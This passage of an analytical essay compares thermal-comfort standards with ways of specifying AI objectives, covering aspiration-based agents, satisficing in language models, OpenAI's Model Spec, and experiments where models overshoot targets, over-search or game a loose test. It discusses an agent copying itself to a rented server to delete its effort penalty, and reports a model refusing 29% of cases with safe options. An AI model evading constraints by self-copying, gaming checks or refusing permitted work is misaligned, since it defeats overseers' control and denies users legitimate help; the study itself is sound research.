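| Full heating | 100 kWh | 10 |
| Moderate heating | 60 kWh | 9 |
| Frost protection only | 20 kWh | 1 |

On a graph of energy against hours, the three policies are the corners of a triangle. The agent can reach any point in the triangle by choosing among them at random with suitable probabilities. Moderate heating alone meets the manager's request. If the manager asked for at most 50 kWh and at least 7 hours, the agent could use moderate heating with probability three-quarters and frost protection otherwise. If the manager asked for 9 hours with 50 kWh, no mixture of the three would be enough. Either the agent would have to find a better policy or the manager would have to relax the request, which is useful to know before the day begins.

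The full set of feasible totals can have a complicated shape, so the method uses a simpler shape inside it. For d measures it needs d + 1 reference policies, so two measures need three policies. To find them, the agent aims at an acceptable point from different directions, calculates a policy for each direction, and stops when the policies' totals surround the point. Dima and colleagues have no proof of how long this takes, but in their experiments with random environments, the number of attempts appeared to grow only in proportion to the number of measures.

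### From one decision to the next

A plan that is acceptable at first can later become impossible. The method prevents this by passing an updated aspiration set from each step to the next, so what remains is always feasible.

With a single measure, the aspiration set is an interval. Suppose the agent chooses between low heating (20 kWh) and high heating (40 kWh) in the morning and again in the afternoon, so the total is between 40 and 80 kWh. The manager accepts an expected total of 50 to 60 kWh.

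If the agent chooses low heating in the morning, the day's total can still be anywhere from 40 to 60 kWh, which includes the whole aspiration. The agent then subtracts the 20 kWh it has used, so the afternoon starts with an aspiration of 30 to 40 kWh.

High heating in the morning is harder to fit, because the total will then be between 60 and 80. The agent shifts its aspiration up just enough to fit this range, to between 60 and 70. That is too high on its own, so the agent would have to balance it with some chance of choosing low heating. But if low heating keeps the full interval of 50 to 60, any chance of high heating pushes the upper end of the mixture above 60, so the agent can't choose high heating at all.

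It can if it first shrinks the intervals. Halving their width gives 60 to 65 for high heating and 52.5 to 57.5 for low. The agent can now choose high heating with a probability of up to one-third, because at one-third the mixture runs from 55 to 60, but it has a narrower interval to work with in the afternoon. The designer uses the shrinking schedule to set how much freedom the agent has now and how much it keeps for later.

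When there are several measures, the agent does the same using shapes instead of intervals. It picks one candidate action freely, then picks others that would move the expected totals back in other directions. For each candidate, it shifts and shrinks a copy of the aspiration set. It then calculates the mixture of candidates that makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible while keeping the average inside the original set. After acting, it observes the new state and repeats these steps.

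The calculation is manageable because the preparation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, and each step grows in proportion to the number of actions. An engineer could write down a reasonable model of a building's states and their probabilities, but no such model exists for an agent that sends emails and writes software. When there is no model, Dima and colleagues suggest learning the reference policies by trial and error, and report that this looks workable for a single measure. In either case, the agent keeps the totals it expects within the set, not the totals that occur, so the guarantee is only as good as the model.

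### Half the hours at 15°C and half at 30°C

Suppose the manager asks for an expected average temperature between 20 and 24°C. The agent keeps the office at 15°C for half the hours and at 30°C for the other half. The average is 22.5°C, near the middle of the range, but the office is never comfortable.

Averaging over chance can cause the same problem as averaging over time. If the agent tosses a coin each morning and runs the whole day at either 15 or 30°C, the expected temperature is again 22.5°C. The earlier request for 7 hours in the zone with 50 kWh had this problem too. The agent fulfilled it on average, but on one day in four the staff had only one comfortable hour.

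A squared penalty doesn't have this weakness, since it adds 49 or 64 units when the temperature is 7 or 8°C away from 22°C, whatever happens in the next hour. The aspiration method needs a different measure. Dima and colleagues show that a measure can be 1 if an event happened and 0 if it didn't. Its expected total is then the event's probability. The user can require this probability to be at least α for each desirable event and at most β for each undesirable one.

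The same idea works for hours. In each occupied hour the agent adds 1 if the room is inside the comfort zone and 0 if it isn't, then divides the total by the number of hours, N:

share in zone = (hours inside the zone) / N, with an expected value of at least 0.95

The office that alternates between 15 and 30°C now scores 0 instead of looking nearly perfect. The comfort zone can also have any shape, including one with gaps, because a program only has to check whether each hour is inside it. The aspiration set must be convex, but it is now the range of acceptable shares of hours inside the zone, from 0.95 to 1, which is convex whatever the zone's shape.

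Because the share is still an expected value, the agent could reach 0.95 by keeping the office comfortable for 95% of the hours in every year, or by having a 95% chance of a perfect year and a 5% chance of a year with no comfortable hours at all. The requirement does limit the risk of a bad year, since the chance that at least half the hours fall outside the zone can be at most 10%. If that risk is too high, the manager can instead require a probability of at least 0.9 that the office spends at least 95% of the year's hours in the zone. The agent's model must then include a count of the comfortable hours so far, which makes it larger.

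Like the exceedance hours in comfort standards, the share doesn't measure how far the room is outside the zone. The manager can add degree-hours as another measure, or allow at most a 0.1% chance that the room ever falls below 15°C. Each added measure has its own limits, and the agent never has to weigh it against the others.

### What to do with the remaining freedom

A maximizer usually has one best action, or a few that tie. An agent with an aspiration set often has many acceptable ones, and the designer can use this freedom to make it more cautious. Dima and colleagues discuss several criteria:

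- Low variance. The agent prefers actions that make the actual totals likely to be near the expected ones. This would discourage the coin toss between 15 and 30°C.
- Low disordering potential. The agent avoids states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose. An office agent would rather adjust a valve than take control of the whole building's network, even if both gave the same temperature.
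- Closeness to a default policy, such as one learned from human building managers. This is similar to the base distribution of a quantilizer.

They advise against fully minimizing any of these, because that would bring back the problems of maximization. Instead, the agent adds the criteria together into a risk score g for each action, then picks an action at random with probability proportional to e^(−β × g). If β is 1 and two actions have risk scores of 1 and 3, the agent picks the first 88% of the time and the second 12%. They reason that a random action "is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

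How well a random choice works depends on how many of the acceptable actions are harmful, so it works better in an office, where most schedules are harmless, than in a chemical plant. The agent also has less freedom to choose as the aspiration gets more demanding. If only one policy can keep the office in the zone for 99% of hours with 40 kWh a day, the agent has to follow it, however risky it is.

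A satisficer with one measure is a special case of this method, in which the interval runs from the threshold to the highest total the agent could reach. As the interval moves and shrinks during the day, its upper end can drop below the maximum. The agent is then no longer a pure satisficer, because it has to avoid doing too much as well as too little. The designer can also set an upper limit from the beginning, which a plain threshold doesn't allow.

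### Thresholds and floors in language models

Researchers have also applied satisficing to language models, which have no list of states and whose outputs are scored by other models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes a method that works while the model generates its answer. It requires secondary qualities such as harmlessness to pass a threshold, rather than seeking the best score on every quality.

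To set the threshold, the researchers grouped a model's answers by their harmlessness score and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was really harmless. Above a score of −12, about 90% were, so there seemed to be little need to raise the score further. This resembles the flat middle of the comfort curve. But about one answer in ten above the threshold was still judged harmful, and whether that is tolerable depends on the harm. The threshold also comes from one scoring model and one judge, so the experiment would need to be repeated before −12 could be used for another system.

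A fixed threshold leaves the question of what to do when no option reaches it. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, took an answer from the economist Reinhard Selten, whose theory of aspiration adaptation describes how people with several goals adjust what they ask for. They built it into a small language model that chooses between actions proposed by another system, such as ways to respond to a cyberattack. Each option gets a score from 0 to 4 on each goal, and each goal has an aspiration level and a floor. There are four cases:

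- If an option meets every aspiration with room to spare, the model raises the aspiration for the most urgent goal.
- If options meet the aspirations without room to spare, the levels stay the same and the order of urgency decides.
- If no option meets the aspirations, the model lowers one goal chosen in advance, one step at a time, but never below its floor.
- If every option is below a floor on some goal, the model refuses them all.

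This would help the office agent on the night when the heating can't reach 20°C. The manager could name temperature as the goal to relax, with a floor of 17°C. The agent would try for 19°C, then 18°C, and call the manager if it couldn't keep the room above 17°C.

Hegelich and colleagues compared the model with simpler versions of the same size. A version that had to choose one of the proposed actions never refused, even when the only options were to wipe a live database or crack the administrator's password. Adding only a "none of these" option made it refuse all such traps in one set of tests. But that version never changed its decision when the priorities or floors changed, because it wasn't given either.

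Writing the current priorities into the prompt solved most of this. The prompted version got 78% of 352 security tests right, compared with 83% for the version with Selten's procedure. On another 200 tests, the prompted version got 86% right and the version with the procedure 82%. So the full procedure didn't clearly make better decisions than stating the aspirations in words. Its main advantage is that an engineer can trace every refusal to a specific score that fell below its floor. But the score is still the model's own estimate, and in the security tests the model responded correctly to a changed floor in only 24 of 48 pairs. It was also overcautious, refusing in 29% of one set of cases where a safe option was available.

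### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers of large language models also write objectives in ordinary language. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and uses it to guide training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the version of 29 October 2026, which is based on five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open about its work, support people's ability to choose for themselves (which OpenAI calls human agency), and act with care. OpenAI also says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

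OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to an acceptable region than to a quantity to maximize. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection.

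*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the previous one and distinguishes several levels. The red lines haven't changed. Root-level rules come only from the Spec. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, while guidelines are weak defaults that context can override without an explicit request.

Suppose a building-software company uses a GPT model to run an office's heating and limits the temperature to 20 to 24°C. If the staff ask for 23°C, the model should set it. If they ask for 27°C, it should explain that it can't. If they ask for 24°C on a morning when the afternoon sun will overheat the room, it should warn them, not quietly set 22°C because it thinks they will be happier. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

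Two of the changes concern how firmly the limits hold. The model may not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly, so the office agent couldn't ask another program to set 27°C. The model must also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. However, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports another AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

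The biggest difference from a comfort zone is that the boundary is defined in words. If two engineers disagree about whether a room's PMV is above +0.5, they can trace the difference to a measurement or an assumption, because they use the same formula. But the model has to judge for itself whether an action respects "human agency" while deciding what to do. Examples near the boundary would help show where it lies. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

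OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. If the Spec were written like a comfort standard, it would also have to state how often the models may fall short and how someone outside the company could check.

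## Whether an AI agent given a range behaves moderately

An acceptable range limits which outcomes count as good, but not how much an agent does to reach one of them. The agent may also fail to follow the range. Asking what a perfect optimizer of the written objective would do helps distinguish a bad objective from a disobedient agent. If it would misbehave, the objective is wrong and a more obedient agent won't help. If it would behave well, the agent is at fault, and rewriting the objective may achieve little.

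### A hundred paperclips and a rented server

An agent whose only goal is for a bin to contain exactly 100 paperclips may still have reason to act once the bin holds 100. It can't be certain that the count is right or will stay right, because the scale may be faulty or somebody may take a paperclip tomorrow. If the agent maximizes the probability of being on target, it can always recount, buy a second scale or build a wall around the bin.

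One remedy is to penalize effort. Suppose the agent scores 1 point for being on target and is 99% sure that it is. Each precaution removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt but carries a penalty of 0.001 points. The first precaution raises the probability to 99.9%, which adds 0.009 points to the expected score, so the agent takes it. A second would add only 0.0009 points, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops.

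The standard objection to this remedy among AI safety researchers is that the agent could rent a server, copy its own program onto it, and delete the penalty for effort from the copy. The copy would then take every precaution it could find. Making the copy takes the original agent little effort and brings it a small benefit, so even an agent that is penalized for effort has a reason to do it.

Defenders of bounded goals reply that a sensible agent has several goals, and a copy that fortifies the bin uses money, energy and space that the other goals need. They also point out that someone who orders 100 paperclips usually wants to take them away and use them, and that an agent whose task ends on delivery has nothing left to guard.

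The reply about resource use works only if the objective penalizes resource use wherever it occurs. In the example, the objective penalizes the agent's own effort but not the copy's. If it also subtracted 0.001 units for each of the copy's precautions, the agent would gain nothing by delegating. But then somebody has to measure the resources used by everything the agent starts, and a capable agent might find resources that nobody is measuring.

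A threshold removes part of the incentive. An office agent that needs the room to be in the comfort zone for an expected 95% of hours has no reason to aim for 99.99%. However, it could still build a stronger optimizer to reach 95%, so the designer has to forbid that separately, as OpenAI does when it bars its models from getting around a prohibition by delegating. None of the experiments below gave an agent the opportunity to build another agent, so the objection remains theoretical here.

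### Sitting at the edge

An agent that has to stay in the comfort zone and also save energy will hold the room at whichever limit is cheaper. In summer that is the warm limit, a PMV of +0.5. This table uses the PPD formula to compare three ways of running the office of thirty, all of which meet the standard:

| PMV during the summer | Average PPD | Dissatisfied people out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 5.0% | 1.5 |
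| Spread evenly from -0.5 to +0.5 | 6.7% | 2.0 |
| Always +0.5 | 10.2% | 3.1 |

Holding the room at the edge therefore leaves about one more person dissatisfied than letting it vary. At +0.5 nearly all the dissatisfied people are too hot, and since people's preferences last, mostly the same three people will be uncomfortable all summer. If conditions vary across the zone, those three get some cooler days.

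Mistakes also do the most damage at the edge of the range. If the designer's clothing estimate makes the calculated PMV 0.2 too low, the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants rises from 5.0% to 5.8% in a room meant to be neutral, but from 10.2% to 15.3% in a room held at the warm limit. A committee may have set the limit at 0.5 expecting most rooms to be well inside it, and an agent that holds rooms at the limit uses up that margin.

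In the agent's defence, comfort standards treat all conditions inside the zone as equally good so that operators can choose the cheapest. The field votes that Li and colleagues analysed also suggest that being at the edge of the zone affects comfort less than the formula predicts, though they can't show how people feel after a whole summer at the warm limit.

A perfect optimizer would also stay at the edge of the range, so any fix belongs in the specification. A manager who objects can require the weekly average PMV to be within 0.2 of neutral, in addition to the limit of 0.5 for every hour. Narrowing the range by the likely measurement error would protect against errors in the sensor readings and clothing estimates, though the agent would then stay at the new edge.

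### What the region leaves out

An edge-seeking agent stops at the limits of the ranges it is given, but it has no limit to stop at for variables the specification leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when such omissions are harmful.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's objective covers only some of the attributes, and its score rises whenever one of them does.

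They prove that if the agent's optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the state wouldn't be final, because the agent could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute that counts, and get a higher score.

That may be harmless if the floors are high. Their main theorem is that, for any level of well-being, however low, optimization will eventually push the person to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every such incomplete objective exactly when the feasible states above any given level of well-being form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

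Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the others at 7, and the floors are at zero:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Agent's score | True value |
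|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent's score rises throughout. The true value rises until all four attributes are equal and then falls below where it began.

The proof depends on a score that always increases with more of the attributes it covers. A range doesn't meet that condition, because once the office is between 20 and 24°C, an agent scored only on the range gains nothing by taking more resources from the ventilation. But most office agents also have to save energy, and their score keeps rising as they save more, so an agent with no minimum for fresh air closes the ventilation dampers. Writing temperature as a range therefore doesn't protect the omitted variables if another part of the objective is open-ended. Even without an energy goal, the agent might close the dampers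 by chance, since nothing in its objective requires them to stay open.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to have the agent leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any increase in its score is a real improvement. This is hard to arrange because there are many omitted attributes and nobody has a full list of them.

The other remedy is for the person to keep updating the objective so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates. In the example, the person would let the agent run until all four attributes are at 5 and then switch it off. The no-waste condition is essential because an agent that might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue can do serious harm before the first update, so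 the safest choice is never to start it.

### Two levels for a hundred steps

Language models aren't perfect optimizers, so the arguments above can't predict what they will do. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two of them on four text-only tasks, with 100 steps per run and 10 runs per model:

- Keep one level near its target while random changes push it up and down.
- Do the same for two independent levels at once.
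- Harvest from a stock of food that regrows more slowly when less of it is left.
- Divide up to 10 units per step between two goals, where each extra unit for a goal earns less than the last.

In the tasks with levels, the model decides how much to consume at each step. Consuming raises the level, and if the level is too high, the model can only wait for random changes to bring it down. Deviations inside a band of 10 around the target carry no penalty. A very simple rule would do well: consume the difference when the level is below the target, and otherwise consume nothing.

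Both models largely succeeded with one level. With two, they often let one of them run away. These are three of the failed runs by GPT-4o-mini, in which the target for each level was 100:

| What happened to level B | Level A at step 100 | Level B at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The model kept consuming 5 units when B was already far too high | 3 above target | 131 above target |
| B stayed near its target until step 41, then climbed | 5 above target | 227 above target |
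| The model consumed more and more at each turn | 3 above target | 10,978 above target |

In the last of these runs, the model consumed 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 for B, starting at step 31. By step 99 it was consuming 325, and B ended at 111 times its target. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a different problem in one run, using only the amounts 0 and 7 for a long stretch.

The harvesting task produced milder failures. In one run, GPT-4o-mini let the stock grow to its maximum of 20 and then harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in a repeating cycle. The stock returned to 20 even after a harvest of 4, so the model could have taken 4 every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much, which slowed the regrowth.

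When dividing units between two goals, the models often ended up giving everything to one. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it put all 10 units into the same goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that a hint to balance the goals helped notably, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o-mini still finished with totals of 125 and 1,105.

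They also write that models usually don't recover once they start to fail, though some runs went well to the end. They published selected failures instead of averages, partly because averaging can hide a runaway. If A ends 200 above its target in one run and B ends 200 above its target in another, the averages make the two levels look balanced. That is a good reason to look at single runs, but a count of failed runs wouldn't have this problem, and readers have to work out that count from the raw logs.

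### Was the objective at fault?

The reward in BioBlue may itself encourage excess. The model receives a reward for consuming and a penalty only outside the band, and its instructions are to "optimise for the best rewards". A perfect optimizer would therefore have some reason to keep each level towards the top of the band, and would go past the top if the reward for another unit exceeded the penalty. Some of the smaller overshoots could be failures of the specification.

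This doesn't explain the large deviations very well. In the runs in the table, the model ended with A within 5 units of its target and B more than 100 units above its target. The two levels were independent and followed the same kind of rule, so a perfect optimizer would have treated them alike. The models also behaved correctly for a while before their behaviour changed, although the objective stayed the same. Most of the runaway behaviour therefore looks like a failure to follow the objective.

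Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several hypotheses about the cause without settling on one. One is that models start to copy their own recent actions instead of responding to the situation. Another is that training teaches them to add goals together linearly, which makes it acceptable to neglect one goal completely if the other does well enough.

The copying hypothesis fits the details best. A text predictor continuing a pattern would produce both the sequence 15, 20, 25, 30 and the cycle of 2, 3 and 4. The hypothesis would also be easy to test. The models didn't need the history of earlier steps to do these tasks, so someone could rerun the tasks showing the model only the current levels. If the runaways disappeared, designers could prevent them by trimming the history.

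The February 2026 version still reports only GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024. Much stronger models have replaced them, so the runs are evidence that this kind of failure is possible, but weak evidence of how often it happens in late 2026.

### Searching on after a good answer

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and larger models, including GPT-5, on a task where "good enough" has an exact definition. The model chooses a setting for a physics simulation, such as how fine a grid to use. A finer grid is more accurate but takes more computation. The model has up to ten attempts, and after each one it receives feedback on whether the result was accurate enough and how much computation it has used so far.

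The five models succeeded in 66 to 81% of these tasks. On average, they used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as a scan that tries the possible settings in order.

In one log from a fluid-flow problem, the model clearly failed to stop. Its first attempt, with a grid resolution of 20, passed the accuracy test and used 2.7 million operations. The model then tried 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, and the last of these failed the test. By then it had used 40.6 billion operations in total. Cao and colleagues describe this as an increase of over 1,500 times, but by their own figures it is about 15,000 times.

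They class this as a misunderstood instruction, because the model knew that every attempt added to the cost. But the example instructions they print begin by asking for the "optimal parameter", which gives a model that takes them literally a reason to keep looking. The wording probably doesn't fully explain the behavior, because their conclusions held across 25 variations of the prompt. A direct test would be to ask for any setting that passes and see whether the model stops sooner.

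The models also made the opposite mistake. In a heat-flow problem, one model chose such a loose tolerance that the solver stopped after a single iteration. The test compared two solutions that the solver had barely changed and passed because they showed no difference, so the model stopped. The specification was at fault, because a perfect optimizer set to pass the test with as little computation as possible would have done the same.

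Other work finds errors in both directions. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes small tool-using agents that keep querying a source after judging its results useless. In its tests with a source that kept failing, the limit on effort became a target for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which tended to answer at the eighth action when given a budget of 8 and at the sixteenth when given a budget of 16.

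Stating the stopping rule or the cost in the instructions wasn't enough to fix this. Having the surrounding program enforce a rule worked better, and the agents then stopped at the same point under both budgets. So if a designer can write "good enough" as a test that a program can run, letting the program end the search is safer than relying on the model to do it.

### Language models running simulated offices

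Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ThermoLLM*, gave a recent OpenAI model, GPT Sol-6, control of a simulated office with five zones. Every 15 minutes the model set a heating and a cooling temperature for each zone. The aim was to save energy and keep the PMV between -0.5 and +0.5 while people were present. They compared it with other controllers over one week in January and one in June, in three climates. These are the results for Chicago:

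| Controller | Mean PMV, January | Outside the range | Mean PMV, June | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seasonal rules | -0.48 | 62% | -0.20 | 18% |
| Reinforcement learning | -0.25 | 31% | -0.03 | 23% |
| Learned model with planning | -0.25 | 20% | -0.19 | 33% |
| ThermoLLM | -0.26 | 5% | -0.01 | 20% |

In January the language model broke the limits less often than any other controller, and in June only the fixed rules did better. Its mean PMV was almost exactly neutral in June and further from neutral in January, yet a fifth of the June readings were outside the range, compared with a twentieth in January. Judging the controller by its mean PMV would therefore wrongly rank June above January.

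The fixed rules show the risk of staying near the edge of a range. Their winter range was 20 to 23.5°C, and the mean PMV of -0.48 suggests that the rooms were near the bottom of that range for most of the week. With the average so close to the limit, ordinary variation put 62% of the readings outside it.

The language model may have kept the room near the edge of the range in January too. If the readings had followed a bell curve with the reported mean and spread, about 27% would have been outside the range, but only 5% were. Either many readings were just inside the cool limit, or the few violations were large. The difference matters to the people in the room, but the summary figures fit both explanations.

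The reinforcement learning controller's violations are harder to attribute to the controller itself. Its reward added a comfort penalty to an energy penalty, so even a perfect optimizer of that reward might have broken the limits.

ThermoLLM shows no sign of a runaway, even though a week contains 672 decisions, far more than the 100 in BioBlue. This may be partly because of the design. The model saw only the last ten steps of history, so an old pattern had less chance to build up. A separate program also rejected any heating setpoint outside 12 to 23.25°C and any cooling setpoint outside 23.25 to 30°C, and used simple rules instead. It did this in only 0.07% of cases. In BioBlue, nothing prevented a model from consuming 325 units at once. The ThermoLLM trial is good evidence that a recent model can mostly keep to a comfort range with these protections, but it can't show what the model would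 do without them.

The form of the input also affected how consistent the results were. In five repeats of the June week in Arizona, ThermoLLM used 304.8 kWh with a standard deviation of 0.3. Another controller used the same language model but received summaries of research papers at each step. It used 335 kWh with a standard deviation of 36, so a single good run would be weak evidence of how it usually performs.

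### Less electricity and staler air

A ventilation system has to maintain air quality as well as temperature. In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026), GPT-5 ran the dampers, fan and cooling valve of a simulated ventilation system for five summer days, with no training on that building. It used 6.8 to 7.4% less electricity than a strong set of standard control rules, but it brought in less outdoor air and kept carbon dioxide within its limit less often.

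GPT-5 received the carbon dioxide readings, so its inputs included air quality. The result is what one would expect from an agent that weighs air quality against energy instead of treating air quality as a limit. A controller trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator saved less energy (4.5%) but outperformed the standard rules on both temperature and carbon dioxide. An evaluation that counted only electricity would have ranked GPT-5 above that controller.

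Shioda and colleagues also found a reason to distrust fine distinctions between actions. During training, the reinforcement learning controller learned to estimate how good each action was. Across 470 actions, these estimates had a correlation of 0.9995 with the results of simulating the actions. But when the researchers used the estimates to choose among actions in the same situation, the chosen action was the best one in only 7 of 30 situations. The correlation was high mostly because the estimates separated good situations from bad ones. An agent that uses such a score to pursue the last fraction of a percent of performance may be choosing actions mostly because of errors in the estimates.

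### Evidence from real buildings

Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and judged none of the systems ready for routine use. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 relied on simulation. One "field study" of a hospital's cooling plant actually used a simulator calibrated to the plant. Only four of the 66 were pilots, and two of these reported on the same programme, Office-in-the-Loop, in which a language model set temperatures in real offices using sensor data and occupants' feedback.

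Bhatt and colleagues cite a real-office trial of this kind in which a language model cut energy use by 47.9% relative to the baseline and reduced comfort dissatisfaction by 26.3%. Such large gains in both may be due as much to a poor baseline as to the model. In an overcooled office, for example, raising the temperature a little will save energy and make people more comfortable.

For now, Neubauer and colleagues recommend that a language model only suggest setpoints, and that a controller based on a physical model of the building approve them. This would catch a runaway or a setpoint outside the limits, but not edge-seeking or a variable missing from the specification, because the suggestions would still meet every stated requirement. Finding those problems requires complaints or surveys from occupants, preferably over a long period. None of the seven studies in the review that dealt mainly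 with comfort followed occupants through the seasons.

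## Applying tolerated dissatisfaction and override records to AI agents

Comfort engineers state what share of people may be dissatisfied, and building managers can check the result against a log of overrides. AI developers have similar evidence, since people rate a model's answers and interrupt or correct an agent while it works. But developers usually average the ratings, and some turn the corrections directly into a reward for training.

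### One score for everybody

Many developers train language models partly on human comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, usually with this formula:

chance that a person prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

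Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Training then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores.

Suppose 70% of people always prefer a long answer and 30% always prefer a short one. The formula fits these choices with a score difference of 0.85, the same as if every person were nearly indifferent and chose the long answer 70% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether people disagree or are unsure. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the underlying assumption as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. The scores also omit people's reasons. Zhou and colleagues point out that a rater may prefer an answer because it is truer, more cautious, more polite or just shorter.

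Training can then make the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. The standard method multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training follows the scores. If the model starts by giving long and short answers equally often and β is 5, it ends up giving the long answer 98.6% of the time, so the 30% who wanted a short answer almost never get one.

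Averaging doesn't always favour the majority. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data, this kind of reward model ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative. This is the Borda rule, a voting method that tends to favour compromises few people strongly dislike. But many developers first replace the raters' choices with a majority vote, which removes the difference between a 51% majority and a 99% one.

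Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how well a single reward model predicts the choices of a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied the ratio of the groups in the training data:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
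| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. A developer could easily miss this, because if the test data had the same 10:1 mix as the training data, overall accuracy would be 69%, the same as with equal groups.

### An 80% score with a group at 40%

Suppose a company has an assistant with 1,000 users, of whom 800 are experts who like brief answers and 200 are beginners who need explanations. It tests three versions and asks users whether they are satisfied:

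| Version | Satisfied experts | Satisfied beginners | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 720 (90%) | 80 (40%) | 80.0% |
| Medium | 656 (82%) | 140 (70%) | 79.6% |
| Long | 600 (75%) | 150 (75%) | 75.0% |

If the company requires 80% satisfaction overall, as ASHRAE does for a building, only the brief version passes, and it leaves most beginners dissatisfied. If the company instead requires at least 70% in each group and then picks the highest overall score, it chooses the medium version. This satisfies 60 more beginners and 64 fewer experts than the brief version, so the group minimum reduces the number of satisfied users by four out of a thousand.

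A company that wanted the worst-off group to do as well as possible would choose the long version, which satisfies ten more beginners than the medium version but 56 fewer experts. A floor works more like an acceptable range, because once a group has reached it, the company can consider other things. Somebody still has to choose the level, and none of the three versions would meet a floor of 80%.

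Unlike an office with one thermostat, software can give experts the brief version and beginners the long one, which satisfies 870 people. But the company has to know which users are beginners, and the beginners' 75% satisfaction rate is an average that may hide a smaller, less satisfied group.

### Methods that protect a group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a language model for the worst-off group of users. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the model for that group.

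In one test, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model. For the group that was a minority in the skewed data, the new method won 60% of comparisons. A single reward model won 45% when trained on a 10:1 mix and 52% when trained on a 1:1 mix. The 1:1 result is the fairer comparison because the new method learned its groups from evenly split data. The users were simulated and the test had only 50 questions, so the eight-point advantage is modest evidence.

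*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adjusts more gradually, by increasing a group's weight in training when the model predicts that group's preferences badly. Both methods can give too much weight to a group that is hard to satisfy for reasons training can't fix. If beginners could never get above 50%, a rule that always helps the worst-off group would keep making results worse for experts in exchange for tiny gains for beginners.

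Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this by comparing each group's satisfaction with what that group could have had. A group's distortion is the highest average satisfaction it could get from any fixed mix of answers, divided by the satisfaction it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would with the best fixed mix. Their method can give different answers to people in different groups, and the groups may overlap.

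They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that ignores groups, which means the group got roughly 93% of the satisfaction available to it instead of 78%. The developer must name the groups before training. The error depends on how many people from each group are in the data, so a group that makes up 1% of users needs about 20 times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 20%.

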